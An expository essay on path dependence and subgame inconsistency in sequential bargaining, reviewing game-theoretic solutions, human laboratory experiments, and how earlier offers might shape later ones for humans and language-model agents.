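# Path dependence and subgame inconsistency in bargaining between AI agents

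## Sequential bargaining and why the past should not matter

In sequential bargaining, one party makes an offer, the other accepts or refuses it, and after a refusal the talks may continue. Game theorists model this with games simple enough to solve exactly. In the solutions, what a player should offer depends on what can still happen (how much is left to divide, who moves next, when the talks end) and not on how the players reached that point.

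People in laboratory experiments often depart from this. Researchers began asking more recently whether AI agents do too. Most of these agents run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. Path dependence is behaviour that varies with past events even though the remaining game is the same. Some of it is reasonable. The unreasonable part is called subgame inconsistency, and defining it takes a little game theory.

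### The games and their solution

In the ultimatum game, the simplest bargaining game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection, both get nothing or, in some versions, a fixed payoff. In the alternating-offers game, the player who rejects an offer makes the next one, usually over a sum that has lost value. The discount factor is the fraction of its value that the sum keeps from one stage to the next. With a discount factor of 0.5, a sum of 100 shrinks to 50 after one rejection and to 25 after two.

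Discounting can represent impatience or the risk that talks collapse. *Backward Induction or Forward Reasoning* (Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser, 2012) built that risk into the rules. After a rejection in its shortest game, there was a 0.6 probability that 60 remained to be divided; otherwise, the game ended and both players got nothing. A player who expects to take the whole 60 therefore has an expected payoff of 36, and the analysis is the same as if the sum had shrunk to 36.

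Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best one given the other's plan, is a natural way to predict play, but it rules out almost no outcomes in bargaining. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) shows why with an ultimatum game over two indivisible units. If player 2 plans to reject everything except an offer of both units, player 1 can do no better than offer both, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But player 2's threat to reject an offer of one unit is not credible, because player 2 would rather have one unit than none. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring each plan to be optimal after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that the plans themselves never produce.

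A subgame is the rest of a game from a given point on, treated as a game of its own. If a game has a last move, backward induction gives its subgame perfect equilibrium by solving from the last decision to the first.

In a two-stage game over 100 with a discount factor of 0.5, player 1 makes the opening offer. If player 2 rejects it, 50 remains and player 2 proposes how to divide it. If player 1 rejects that proposal, both players get nothing.

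We can solve the game backward from the last stage, where player 1 gets nothing by refusing and so accepts whatever player 2 proposes. Player 2 therefore asks for the whole 50. Since rejecting player 1's offer in the first stage would bring player 2 that 50, it turns down anything less and accepts 50 or more. Player 1 should offer 50 at once and keep the other 50, because a lower offer would leave it with nothing.

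Osborne's (2018) lecture slides, *ECO2030*, give the general solution, in which player 1 offers exactly player 2's discount factor when the sum is 1. Player 1's own patience does not affect the offer, since player 1 has nothing to gain by waiting. The offer of 50 is an equal split only because the discount factor is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.25, player 1 should offer 25 and keep 75. Experimenters have to account for this, because in the 0.5 game a proposer who merely likes even splits makes the same opening offer as one who has done the calculation.

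Suppose player 1 offers either 10 or 45 in the first stage, where 45 is close to the equilibrium offer, and player 2 rejects it. Either way, the players then face the same continuation game, the subgame that follows a rejection. Player 2 proposes how to split 50, and both players get zero if player 1 refuses. This is an ultimatum game whose payoffs don't depend on the rejected offer, so player 2 should ask for all 50 in both cases. An insulting first offer can't entitle player 2 to more, since there is only 50 to divide, and a generous one gives it no reason to take less.

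The past is irrelevant here because of the payoffs, not the formalism. A strategy, as Osborne and Rubinstein define it, assigns an action to every history after which the player has to move, so player 2 can plan one counteroffer after a rejected 10 and another after a rejected 45. Such a plan is ruled out because the continuation game has only one equilibrium. If the 50 can be divided only into whole units, the continuation game has two equilibria: one in which the proposer takes everything, and one in which the responder would refuse zero and so gets one unit. The players could then follow one equilibrium after a low opening offer and the other after a high one, without either making a mistake. The difference is only one unit in 50, but it shows that the argument for ignoring history depends on the remaining game having a unique equilibrium.

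### Bargaining without a deadline

The same reasoning applies when the game has more stages, though the division changes. If the 0.5 game has a third stage, player 1 proposes how to divide the last 25 and can keep all of it. In the second stage, player 2 must therefore offer 25 of the 50 to player 1, which leaves 25 for player 2. Player 1 can then open by offering 25 and keep 75. With four stages player 1 keeps 62.5, and with five 68.75. As more stages are added, player 1's share alternates above and below two thirds of the original amount and converges to it.

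Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, solved the game in which offers can alternate for ever. Here there is no last move to start from. What takes its place, in Osborne's presentation, is that every subgame beginning with a proposal by player 1 is identical to every other such subgame, and the same holds for player 2. Let x be the share player 1 keeps whenever player 1 proposes, y the share player 2 keeps whenever player 2 proposes, and d1 and d2 their discount factors. Player 1 need only offer player 2 what waiting one stage would be worth to player 2, so 1 − x = d2·y. By the same reasoning 1 − y = d1·x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

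x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

Player 2 accepts at once. If both discount factors are 0.5, the formula gives two thirds, the value the finite games were approaching. Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, report its predictions for a laboratory experiment. The first mover should get 91 per cent when the discount factors are 0.90 for the first mover and 0.50 for the second, 60 per cent when both are 0.67, and only 18 per cent when they are 0.50 and 0.90. In this model, patience greatly increases a player's share, but the human subjects' final offers ran in exactly the opposite order to these predictions.

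The two equations are based on the assumption that players treat identical subgames identically. Rubinstein proved that with fixed discount factors no other division is a perfect equilibrium, so indifference to the past follows from his proof and does not have to be assumed.

### Three requirements inside backward induction

Backward induction combines rationality, subgame consistency and truncation consistency, and a player can fail one of them while meeting the others. The names of the two consistency conditions come from Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 work on choosing between equilibria, though Berninghaus and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Selten and Güth for the ideas.

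Rationality means that a player picks the action leading to the outcome it likes best. Refusing 5 out of 50 at the last move is therefore irrational for a player 1 who cares only about money, but rational for one who would rather both sides get nothing than accept 5 against 45. For this reason, *A Backward Induction Experiment* (Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues, 2002) allowed for preferences that include the other side's payoff and tested whether human subjects respect backward induction given such preferences, rather than whether they are selfish. It found systematic violations of both consistency conditions.

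Subgame consistency means that a player plays a subgame the same way whether it stands alone or is reached inside a larger game. Suppose that player 2 offers 20 and keeps 30 in a stand-alone ultimatum game over 50. If player 2 is consistent, it also offers 20 in the continuation game, whether the rejected offer was 10 or 45. If it offers 5 after the 10 and 20 after the 45, it violates the condition. None of these is the equilibrium offer, but player 2 can be consistent without being selfish or skilled. Different counteroffers after two histories show a violation even without the stand-alone game for comparison, because they cannot both match what the player would offer there.

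Truncation consistency concerns the future instead. If the second stage is replaced with the payoffs that the players can expect from it, play in the first stage should not change. For example, if the second stage usually ends with 30 for player 2 and 20 for player 1, first-stage play should be the same as in an ultimatum game over 100 in which a rejection pays those amounts outright. A player 2 who accepts 35 when rejection pays a certain 30, but refuses 35 when rejection leads to a second stage worth 30, violates the condition, unless a taste for risk explains the difference. Such a player may be unaffected by the past and simply bad at judging what lies ahead.

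One much-discussed pattern, the disadvantageous counteroffer, does not fit neatly under any of these. A player makes one when it rejects an offer and then proposes a split that would give it less after discounting. For example, player 2 turns down 40 of the 100 and then proposes to keep 30 of the 50. Player 2 may have failed to look ahead, or the low opening may have changed what it was willing to propose. It may also prefer getting 30 while the other side gets 20 to getting 40 while the other side gets 60, in which case it has been rational and consistent throughout. We can't tell which explanation is right from the counteroffer alone.

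### When history may properly matter

Real bargainers, unlike the players in the games so far, do not know everything about each other, so an offer can reveal something about the player who made it. Suppose player 2, about to divide the 50, suspects that player 1 will refuse anything under 20. Demanding all 50 yields 50 if the suspicion is wrong and nothing if it is right, while offering 20 guarantees player 2 30. Demanding everything is therefore better on average as long as player 2 puts the probability that its suspicion is right below 0.4. If player 1's opening offer raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.5, player 2's best counteroffer rises from 0 to 20, and player 2 is not being inconsistent by changing it. Strictly speaking, no subgame starts at this point, because a subgame has to begin where the player to move knows everything relevant that has already happened, and player 2 does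 not know which type of opponent it faces.

Doubt about the opponent's reasoning has a similar effect. Player 1 should never have offered 10, so once it does, player 2 may question whether to keep assuming that player 1 will play flawlessly. *King of the Hill* (2016) cites several theorists who have raised versions of this objection. It also cites a model in which play can leave the backward-induction path under different, arguably attractive, assumptions about beliefs. The concern is slight in a two-stage game, because player 1's last decision requires so little reasoning, but it grows with the number of stages.

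Players who will meet again have a different reason to consider past behavior. Punishing a poor offer today may lead to a better one next month, and the punishment only works if it depends on the record. Something similar can happen within a single negotiation. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) modified Rubinstein's game so that a separate game determines the players' payoffs in every period without agreement. If the players are patient enough, the modified game can have several perfect equilibria, some with long delays, even though everyone is fully rational and fully informed. When the equilibrium is not unique, history is no longer guaranteed to be irrelevant.

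Commitments also matter, because a player committed to taking no less than 40 is in a different position from an uncommitted player, even with the same money to divide. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies a model in which both players can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. This gives the second mover the advantage. As the horizon lengthens and the costs shrink towards zero, the players swap their Rubinstein shares, so at a common discount factor of 0.5 the opening player gets one third instead of two thirds.

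Path dependence is therefore a broader concept than subgame inconsistency. If counteroffers vary with the rejected offer, that is path dependence. To call it subgame inconsistency, an observer must also rule out the reasonable explanations: that the agent learned something about its opponent, expects to deal with it again, or is bound by an earlier promise. (Some formal models also include grudges in a player's preferences.) The same care is needed with spillovers, where a finished game affects behaviour in a later, separate game. A spillover is hard to justify when the new partner is a stranger and the agent learned nothing about strangers from the earlier game.

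### Where a language model keeps the past

An experimenter can make a language-model agent forget an offer it rejected a minute ago, which is not possible with a human subject. This works because past events can affect the agent's behaviour only through its context and its weights. The context is the text the model receives when it acts, including any record of earlier offers. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds to its context. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, but the notes affect the model only when the surrounding software copies them into the context.

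An experimenter can therefore test the definition of subgame consistency almost directly. They can delete the first stage from the context, give the model only an ultimatum game over 50, and compare its proposal with the one it makes when the record shows a rejected offer of 10. The weights are the same in both runs, so any difference beyond the random variation in the model's answers must come from the text.

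Clearing the context does not remove what a model learned in training. The model may have learned from human writing to answer an insult with an insult, or from training games that bargaining hard works. If it learned to bargain hard in every situation, it may offer 5 in every ultimatum game over 50, whether the game stands alone or is embedded in a longer one. It would then pass the consistency test perfectly, even though its behaviour still reflects its past. A habit of retaliation would appear only when the context contains something to retaliate against.

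*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) told five models, all since superseded, to be rational and self-interested, and compared their play with known solutions in 62 bargaining and persuasion settings. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, correlated with the solutions at 0.89 and 0.85, while three ordinary chat models scored between 0.28 and 0.49. These figures measure agreement with theory across games, so a model could score well and still let a rejected offer influence its next one. In one alternating-offers setting, o3 did have rejected offers to respond to, taking an average of 2.17 rounds to reach a deal over 12 runs. Players following the theory would have settled in the first round.

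## How earlier rejections and payoffs change human offers

Experimenters cannot erase a person's memory of a rejected offer, so the nearest substitute is to compare how people play a game on its own with how they play the same game after a rejection. Binmore and colleagues took a similar approach in 2002, comparing outcomes in two-stage bargaining games with outcomes in one-stage games that had varying rejection payoffs.

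Comparing how people play a game after a rejection with how they play it on its own has an advantage over the older method of comparing their offers with the equilibrium. When a proposer offers 40 and the equilibrium offer is 5, the proposer may have reasoned badly, may dislike unequal splits, or may expect the other side to refuse 5, and we can't tell which from the offer alone. Play in the stand-alone game already reflects people's feelings about fairness and their general expectations of each other. If they play the same game differently after a rejection, a constant taste for fair splits can't be the reason.

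To test subgame consistency, researchers can compare the second stage of a two-stage game with a one-stage game that has the same payoffs. To test truncation consistency, they can compare the first stage with a one-stage game in which a rejection gives players what they could expect from the second stage. Binmore and colleagues found systematic violations of both, so a taste for fair splits cannot fully explain why people depart from the theory.

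### Who reaches the second stage

Subgame consistency is harder to test than it looks, because players are not randomly assigned to the second stage. They reach it when one player makes a demand and the other rejects it. The first player may be greedier than average, and the second harder to please. If these pairs bargain differently from the average pair in the stand-alone game, the reason may be their dispositions rather than their experience in the first stage.

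If the same people play both games, an experimenter can compare each person's offers across the two. But people who always play the stand-alone game first may have learned from it, or grown tired, by the time they reach the second stage of the longer game. Having half of them start with the longer game would show how much of any difference in offers comes from the order of play.

Player 2 may also have reasonably concluded that player 1 is greedy and therefore more likely to refuse a low offer. Asking for 90 is much stronger evidence of greed than asking for 60, so if this conclusion explains the larger counteroffers, they should be larger still after a demand for 90. If counteroffers rise by the same amount however modest the rejected demand was, they would need another explanation.

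### Habits from an earlier game

Earlier games can affect how people play later ones, even against new opponents. Zwick and Mak describe a 2007 experiment by Binmore and colleagues that deliberately produced this effect. Subjects first knowingly played against robots that settled on an equal division, the efficient outcome or another focal point, depending on the treatment. When the subjects then played each other, they began as the robots had conditioned them and gradually adjusted until they were playing one of the game's exact Nash equilibria.

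Binmore's group treated the robots as a small-scale model of socialisation. On this account, people bring norms from ordinary life into the laboratory, apply whichever norm the game reminds them of, and abandon it slowly if it serves them badly. Güth and his colleagues had earlier been less confident in the effect of practice. They concluded from ultimatum games and short alternating-offers games that the equilibrium stops predicting behaviour once its division is socially unacceptable. Zwick and Mak think neither side has won the dispute.

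The robot experiment itself shows only that a habit acquired in one phase of a session can carry over into the next and then fade with practice. The habit is hard to defend as an inference about the new opponents, since the subjects knew they had learned it from machines.

### Judging what lies ahead

People violate truncation consistency when they respond differently to a fixed payoff and to a further round of bargaining worth the same amount. How well they allow for later rounds seems to depend on how delay costs them money. They did this badly when delay shrank the sum being divided, in the experiment where final offers ran in the opposite order to Rubinstein's predictions. Zwick and Mak contrast this with games in which delay costs each player a fixed amount per period. In one such experiment, players bargained over 30 Israeli shekels, and delay cost one player 0.1 shekels per period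 and the other 2.5. In theory, the player with the lower cost should get nearly everything, and with experience those players generally did. Players presumably find it easier to exploit an advantage they can see in the instructions than one they have to calculate.

A later version of the fixed-cost game shows that this success is fragile. The sum was 20 dollars, delay cost one player 2 dollars a period and the other 10 cents, and in some games either player could quit, leaving both with nothing but the costs they had already run up. A selfish player never gains by quitting, so backward induction predicts that the option changes nothing. High-cost players used it in only 4 of 108 games. But once players had some experience, the top quarter of low-cost players' opening demands started at 18 dollars without the option and at only 14 with it. When the low-cost player moved first in these later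 games, that player got at least 80 per cent of the sum in 59 per cent of games without the option and in none with it. The option to quit therefore affected demands even though players rarely used it.

### Counteroffers worse than the refused offer

Human bargainers often make disadvantageous counteroffers in experiments. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, studied alternating-offers games with discounting and found that perfect equilibrium, calculated as if players cared only about money, predicted little of their behaviour. The first mover had an advantage whether or not the equilibrium predicted one. They found a similar pattern of rejections and counterproposals in the data from earlier experiments, so the behaviour was not peculiar to their own subjects or instructions.

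Ochs and Roth concluded from this pattern that money did not measure what the bargainers wanted. According to Zwick and Mak, Kahn and Murnighan reached a similar conclusion in a 1993 study. Zwick and Mak add that both pairs of researchers claimed only that bargainers dislike being treated unfairly and look for the least the other side will accept, not that they try to be fair.

The frequency of disadvantageous counteroffers depends heavily on the discount factor, so comparing it across experiments is risky. With a discount factor of 0.9, player 2 can reject 40 out of 100 and still ask for more than 40 of the remaining 90. With a discount factor of 0.25, only 25 remain, so every possible counteroffer after rejecting 40 is disadvantageous. Zwick and Mak describe an experiment with a sum of 60 shekels in which some players had a discount factor of only 0.17. For these players the entire sum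 was worth about 10 shekels one period later, so anyone who refused 11 had to make a disadvantageous counteroffer, and only the refusal needs explaining.

Subgame inconsistency can also produce a disadvantageous counteroffer. Suppose two players are dividing 100 with a discount factor of 0.5, and player 2 rejects an offer of 30, planning to ask for 34 of the remaining 50 as it would in a stand-alone game. If the rejection then makes player 2 more accommodating, it may ask for only 28, which is less than the 30 it turned down. A high count of disadvantageous counteroffers may therefore partly reflect inconsistency rather than people's preferences.

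### When hiding earlier offers made no difference

The experiment in *Concession Bargaining*, which had 288 participants, found no change in how negotiations ended when past offers were hidden. If past offers had a strong influence on bargainers, hiding them should have changed the outcomes.

Pairs of participants had 650 points to divide. If they failed to agree, one received 175 points and the other 25. Both stated a demand at the same time, and if the demands added up to 650 points or less, each got what they asked for. Otherwise they tried again, up to three times in some games and five in others. Participants could not raise their demands between attempts, a concession had to be at least 25 points, and the negotiation broke down at once if neither conceded.

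The experimenters varied what participants knew about earlier attempts. Some saw all the other side's previous demands, others learned only that the previous attempts had failed, and another group wrote down their whole series of demands in advance, with no feedback. The experimenters had expected that seeing a stubborn opponent would cause anger and conflict. In support, they cite a study in which an enforced break of about ten minutes led people to accept more low ultimatum offers.

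Pairs reached agreement in 83 per cent of negotiations when they could see earlier demands, in 89 per cent when they knew only that earlier bargaining had failed, and in 86 per cent when they planned everything in advance, but these differences were not statistically significant. Those who agreed used 97 to 98 per cent of the available points in all three conditions, and the split between the stronger and the weaker party did not differ significantly either. Pairs tended towards equal shares in all conditions. In three quarters of all agreements, at least one party got exactly 325 points, half of the total, even though one side had a clear advantage because it would get more without a deal.

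This is evidence against the idea that the record of past offers generally decides how bargaining turns out. It is weaker evidence about subgame consistency. Participants could not raise their demands, so their only response to an insulting demand was to keep their own demand unchanged, which risked ending the negotiation. The game also has many equilibria, so even perfectly rational players could use earlier demands to settle on one agreement instead of another. The statistical tests compared averages from only 12 groups of eight people per condition. In the games with five attempts, the agreement rate was 75 per cent when demands were visible and 87.5 per cent when participants knew only that earlier attempts had failed. A difference of that size would matter a good deal if it were real, but the test could not distinguish it from chance (p = 0.07).

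Visible demands changed the course of the negotiations. Participants with the higher fallback payment opened about 21 points higher when the other side could see their demands. They then conceded more at each attempt, and by the fifth their demands were roughly level with those of their counterparts in the other conditions. The higher opening cannot be a reaction to earlier attempts, because there were none. It looks like an effort to impress the opponent. The larger concessions that followed may be a response to what the opponent did or simply a retreat from a bluff.

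Participants with the lower fallback payment who knew only that earlier attempts had failed were less likely to keep their demands unchanged than those who had planned in advance, and they lowered their demands faster. Knowing about the failure may have made them more willing to concede. But low-fallback participants who could see everything also knew that earlier attempts had failed, and they did not concede significantly more in statistical terms.

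The experimenters also found that, among pairs that agreed after the first attempt, participants who opened with higher demands ended up with more. They connect this with anchoring, in which later judgements shift towards an opening number. But their calculation combines all three conditions, and in two of them the opponent never saw the opening demand, so it could not have anchored them. People who start high may simply concede little.

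The number of attempts allowed had a clearer effect than the record of past attempts. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 91 per cent with three attempts to 81 per cent with five. Participants with more attempts ahead of them conceded less often and by smaller amounts, and the share of negotiations that broke down because neither side conceded rose from 4 to 18 per cent.

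## Why an earlier offer can change a later one

A rejected offer may reveal something about the opponent, change what a bargainer is willing to accept, or provoke retaliation. It may also trigger a habit learned in some other game. A language model may simply be continuing a pattern in the text. One counteroffer rarely shows which of these caused it, but the explanations lead to different predictions, even about whether a greedy demand should make the next offer more or less generous.

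### Learning about the opponent

Economists usually study this with obstinate types, players who demand a fixed share and never accept less. Nobody can see who is obstinate, so an ordinary player can profit by pretending to be. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, trace the idea to a 1991 model by Myerson in which only one of the players might be obstinate. If both sides are patient, that player gets almost the full share an obstinate type would demand, even when the chance of obstinacy is small. The opponent will hold out only if they believe the player will soon give in, and this becomes harder to believe each time the player refuses to accept less.

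An experiment by Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, provides numbers for a worked example. Participants alternated offers over a sum that lost 10 per cent of its value each round. They had a 25 per cent chance of facing a robot that insisted on 70 per cent of the sum, and they knew this, but not whether their current opponent was a robot. Once they had some practice, 45 per cent of the human players also opened by demanding 70 per cent. For a participant who faces that demand, Bayes' rule gives

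P(robot | demand for 70%) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45) ≈ 0.43

The demand raises the probability that the other player is a robot from 25 to 43 per cent. Suppose the participant rejects it and then makes the last offer of the game, and that any human would accept half. If the participant offers half, they keep 50 per cent of the remaining sum when the other player is human and get nothing when it is a robot. This averages 37.5 per cent at the old probability, but only about 29 at the new one. Offering 70 per cent, which a robot would accept, leaves the participant 30 for certain. The participant should therefore offer half if there was no demand and 70 per cent if there was, although the remaining sum is the same.

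When people imitate robots, a robot's usual demand is weaker evidence that the opponent is a robot. In another version of the experiment, players could quit and take a third of the sum, slightly more than a robot would leave them. Only 13 per cent of human players then opened by demanding 70 per cent, and the same calculation gives a 72 per cent probability that an opponent who does so is a robot. Quitting also becomes the sensible response for a player who is convinced that the opponent will never move, because it yields more than giving in. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, also found that people imitate obstinate computer players, though Fanning and Wolitzky note that many of those subjects still asked for an equal split.

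In a model that Abreu and Gul published in 2000, either side may be obstinate, and ordinary players hold out for a while before conceding. Suppose a player is obstinate with probability z, and the probability that it would have conceded by now is F. If it has not conceded, the opponent should believe it is obstinate with probability z / (1 − F). A player therefore builds a reputation for obstinacy by refusing for longer, at a rate that depends on the demand.

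Suppose player 1 demands 60 out of 100, player 2 demands 70, each is obstinate with probability 0.12, and a deal loses 10 per cent of its value to each of them for every month of delay. Player 2 could take the 40 on offer, so it loses about 4 a month by waiting and gains 30 if player 1 concedes. Player 2 is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when player 1 concedes at a rate of 4/30, or 0.13 a month. The corresponding rate for player 2 is 3/30, or 0.10. Because an ordinary player 1 would concede sooner, player 1's refusals are stronger evidence that it is obstinate. Player 1 would take about 16 months to convince the other side completely, and player 2 about 21. The more modest demand puts player 1 in the stronger position, because in equilibrium both must reach that point at the same moment, and player 2 makes up the difference by conceding at the very start with probability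 0.41.

How strongly a demand suggests that a player is stubborn depends on how often stubborn players make it compared with ordinary players, so a greedier demand is not always stronger evidence. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2025) lets stubborn players choose their opening demand and finds that, when such players are rare, any feasible payoff can arise in equilibrium. Because the theory allows so many outcomes, it is harder to refute.

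Human players fit the simple model only partly. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13 per cent of their participants were obstinate of their own accord. But in the treatment with no robots and no option to quit, only half of those who opened by asking for more than two thirds were still asking for that much in round three. The simple model also predicts that a player who softens a demand at all will give in immediately, since the change proves that the player is not obstinate. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, small changes in demands did not bring immediate agreement in early bargaining experiments.

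The most direct test for learning is to replace the opponent after the rejection. If the bargainer reacts the same way to a new opponent who had no part in the earlier offers, learning about the original opponent can't explain the reaction.

### Commitment by rejection

Someone who turns down an offer of 40 may find it hard to settle for 35 later, whoever the opponent is. Fershtman and Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment*, made this a rule that a player can never accept a smaller share than one it has already rejected. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2002), in *Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline*, suggest that such a rule could reflect the position of a negotiator who acts for someone else and would have trouble explaining a final deal worse than an offer they had refused.

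*Bargaining with history-dependent preferences* (Li, 2007) puts the constraint in the player's preferences instead. Li's players prefer no deal to one that is worth less to them, after discounting, than an offer they could have accepted earlier. If a player with a discount factor of 0.9 rejects 40 out of 100, it needs at least 40/0.9, or 44.4 per cent, of what remains one stage later to do as well, and 49.4 per cent after two stages. Under Fershtman and Seidmann's rule, the same player still needs only 40 per cent, although one stage later that is 40 per cent of 90, or 36.

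Li's condition is hard to meet when delay greatly reduces the value of an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.5, the player would need 80 per cent of the remainder. With a discount factor of 0.25, it would need 160 per cent, so rejecting an offer of 40 rules out any later agreement.

Even patient players can make a deal impossible by rejecting offers. Suppose player 2 rejects 40 per cent in the first stage and player 1 rejects 50 per cent in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, to match the offers they rejected, player 2 needs 49.4 per cent in the third stage and player 1 needs 55.6, which add up to 105 per cent. A generous offer is therefore risky if the other side might refuse it, which helps to explain why players in Li's equilibrium concede gradually. More patient players take longer to agree. In an earlier version, *Bargaining with History Dependent Preferences* (Li, 2004),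 the share of the value lost to delay approaches one half as players become infinitely patient.

Fershtman and Seidmann's rule also causes delay, and a simple case shows how. Calabuig and colleagues describe a buyer who makes every offer until the last stage, when a coin toss decides who proposes. Without any commitment, the seller expects half the sum at the deadline, because the winner of the toss takes everything. A seller who has rejected a share x gets everything after winning the toss and x after losing it, or (1 + x)/2 on average. One stage before the deadline, with a discount factor of 0.9, the seller accepts x only if

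x ≥ 0.9 × (1 + x)/2, which means x ≥ 0.82

The buyer could pay 82 per cent and keep 18, but expects 45 from offering nothing and waiting for the coin toss. So the buyer stalls, and the two sides agree only at the deadline. The commitment doesn't help the seller, who expects 45 per cent with it and would have been offered 45 per cent at once without it. It reduces the buyer's expected share from 55 per cent to 45.

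Real commitments are rarely this rigid, and Calabuig and colleagues work out how rigid they must be for the result to hold. Suppose the seller can go back on a commitment, with a penalty of half a point for every point given up. If the seller can give up at least two thirds of the committed share on these terms, the commitment has no effect and the delay disappears.

Disadvantageous counteroffers are strong evidence against Li's condition as a general description of people. Under Li's assumption, a player who rejects 40 of 100 and then proposes to keep 30 of the remaining 50 likes that proposal less than no deal. Ochs and Roth found that such proposals were common. The 2004 version also has a weaker form, in which players only value such deals less, and this form is consistent with some of these counteroffers.

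This evidence is consistent with Fershtman and Seidmann's rule, because 30 out of 50 is 60 per cent, a larger share than the 40 per cent the player refused. Heggedal and colleagues point out that obstinate types would behave the same way, since someone who always insists on 60 per cent will keep asking for it as the sum shrinks. Evidence against the rule would be a player who refused 40 per cent and then accepted, say, 35 per cent of what remained.

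Earlier offers can also change the remaining game. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, study negotiations in which a concession raises what the other side would get if talks ended. This would happen if an arbitrator split the difference between the last two offers. A bargainer who responds to past offers in such negotiations is not being inconsistent, because those offers affect current payoffs.

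### Reciprocity and inequality aversion

People often explain unselfish bargaining as a concern for fairness, which can mean two things here. An inequality-averse player dislikes ending up with less than the other side, and perhaps also with more. A reciprocal player wants to reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment. Only reciprocity depends directly on how the players reached the current point in the game.

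Suppose player 1 is inequality-averse and counts every unit by which it falls behind player 2 as a loss of one unit. An offer of 15 out of 50 leaves player 1 behind by 20, so it is worth 15 − 20 = −5. Player 1 refuses anything below 16.7, where the offer and the loss cancel out. That threshold is the same whether player 1 opened by offering 10 or 45. If player 2 knows how inequality-averse player 1 is, it has no reason to make different counteroffers in the two cases. If player 2 doesn't know, the opening offer may be informative, but then the counteroffer changes because player 2 has learned about player 1's inequality aversion rather than because of the aversion itself.

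Reciprocity works differently because how much player 2 values player 1's money depends on how player 1 behaves. Suppose the chance that player 1 accepts a counteroffer rises in proportion to the amount offered and reaches certainty at 25 out of 50. A selfish player 2 would offer 25. If an insulting first offer makes player 2 count each unit player 1 gets as a loss of a quarter of a unit, its best counteroffer falls to 20. Player 2 risks a one in five chance of getting nothing because it now wants to keep money from player 1.

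Reciprocity predicts the opposite of what learning usually predicts. A player 2 who takes a greedy demand as a sign of toughness should offer more, but one who takes it as an insult should offer less. Reciprocity also reverses Li's assumption that a generous offer raises what the player who refuses it will settle for. *History-dependent Reciprocity in Alternating Offer Bargaining* (Miettinen, 2010) builds this reversal into a formal model and finds that the delay disappears. As the players become very patient, the responder gets about 62 per cent, so the first mover is at a disadvantage. In Rubinstein's model, equally patient players would divide the sum almost evenly.

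Some evidence from experiments with people favours reciprocity over inequality aversion. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros, with 2 euros for the proposer and nothing for the responder if they failed to agree. In one treatment the responder could first announce a binding minimum. A selfish responder should have asked for 10 euros, but most asked for about half. They were also less aggressive than proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game, who had the same kind of power. Chlaß and Miettinen judge that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit their results best. But these games had no counteroffers, so the experiment can't show whether a rejected offer changes the next one.

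An experimenter could test reciprocity more directly by choosing some of player 1's opening demands at random. Player 1 isn't responsible for a random demand, so a player who punishes greed would have no reason to punish it. If player 2's counteroffer falls as much after a random demand for 90 as after a deliberate one, reciprocity is probably not the cause.

### Habits from other games

A bargainer may also apply a rule that worked in an earlier game without checking whether it suits the present one. The rule might be to split evenly, or to concede a little after every refusal. This explanation assumes only that the two games are similar and that working out a better answer takes effort. It doesn't require the bargainer to have special preferences or any belief about the opponent.

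*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) uses a formula that can express how habit affects a choice. The probability of an action is proportional to its probability before any thought, multiplied by e^(βU), where U is the action's payoff and β measures how much thinking the player can do. Suppose habit makes a player offer an equal split 90 per cent of the time and a low offer 10 per cent of the time, although the low offer would earn 10 points more. The player makes the low offer 23 per cent of the time when β is 0.1, and 94 per cent of the time when β is 0.5. The formula implies that habit should matter less as players think harder or the stakes rise, though Evans and Prokopenko did not design it to explain the effects of rejected offers.

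Habit is the natural explanation for Binmore's 2007 robot experiment, in which people carried over a norm they had learned from machines and then slowly dropped it. It is less clear how much habit affects behaviour within a single negotiation. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues ran a three-round bargaining game in which the equilibrium opening offer was $1.25 and an equal split was $2.50. People offered $2.11 to other people and $1.84 to robots that they knew would play the equilibrium. After being taught backward induction, they offered robots $1.22.

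Fairness can account for only a small part of the gap between $2.11 and $1.25, because nobody needs to be fair to a robot. The rest could come from a habit of dealing with people or from a failure to look ahead. The researchers favour the second explanation, because a record of what participants looked at on the screen showed that they did not examine the later rounds in the order or for the length of time that backward induction requires. One lesson removed almost all of the excess. These were opening offers, so they can't show how people respond to a rejection.

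An experimenter who chooses a habit after seeing the results can use it to explain nearly any behavior. To test the explanation, the experimenter can randomly assign players different practice games and predict how each group will bargain. If groups with very different practice keep responding to the same rejection in the same way, a habit from the practice games is not the reason.

### Continuing a pattern in the text

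A language model bargains by continuing a text that may include every earlier offer. Backward induction uses only the parts of that text that describe the remaining game. Nothing built into text prediction makes the model ignore the rest, so an earlier offer can change a later one.

If the record shows player 2 asking for 60, then 55, then 50, the most likely next number may be 45, even if the rules have since changed and player 2 could now safely ask for more. If the record resembles a quarrel, the most likely next line may be another hostile one, and the model would then retaliate even without anything like a preference for punishment.

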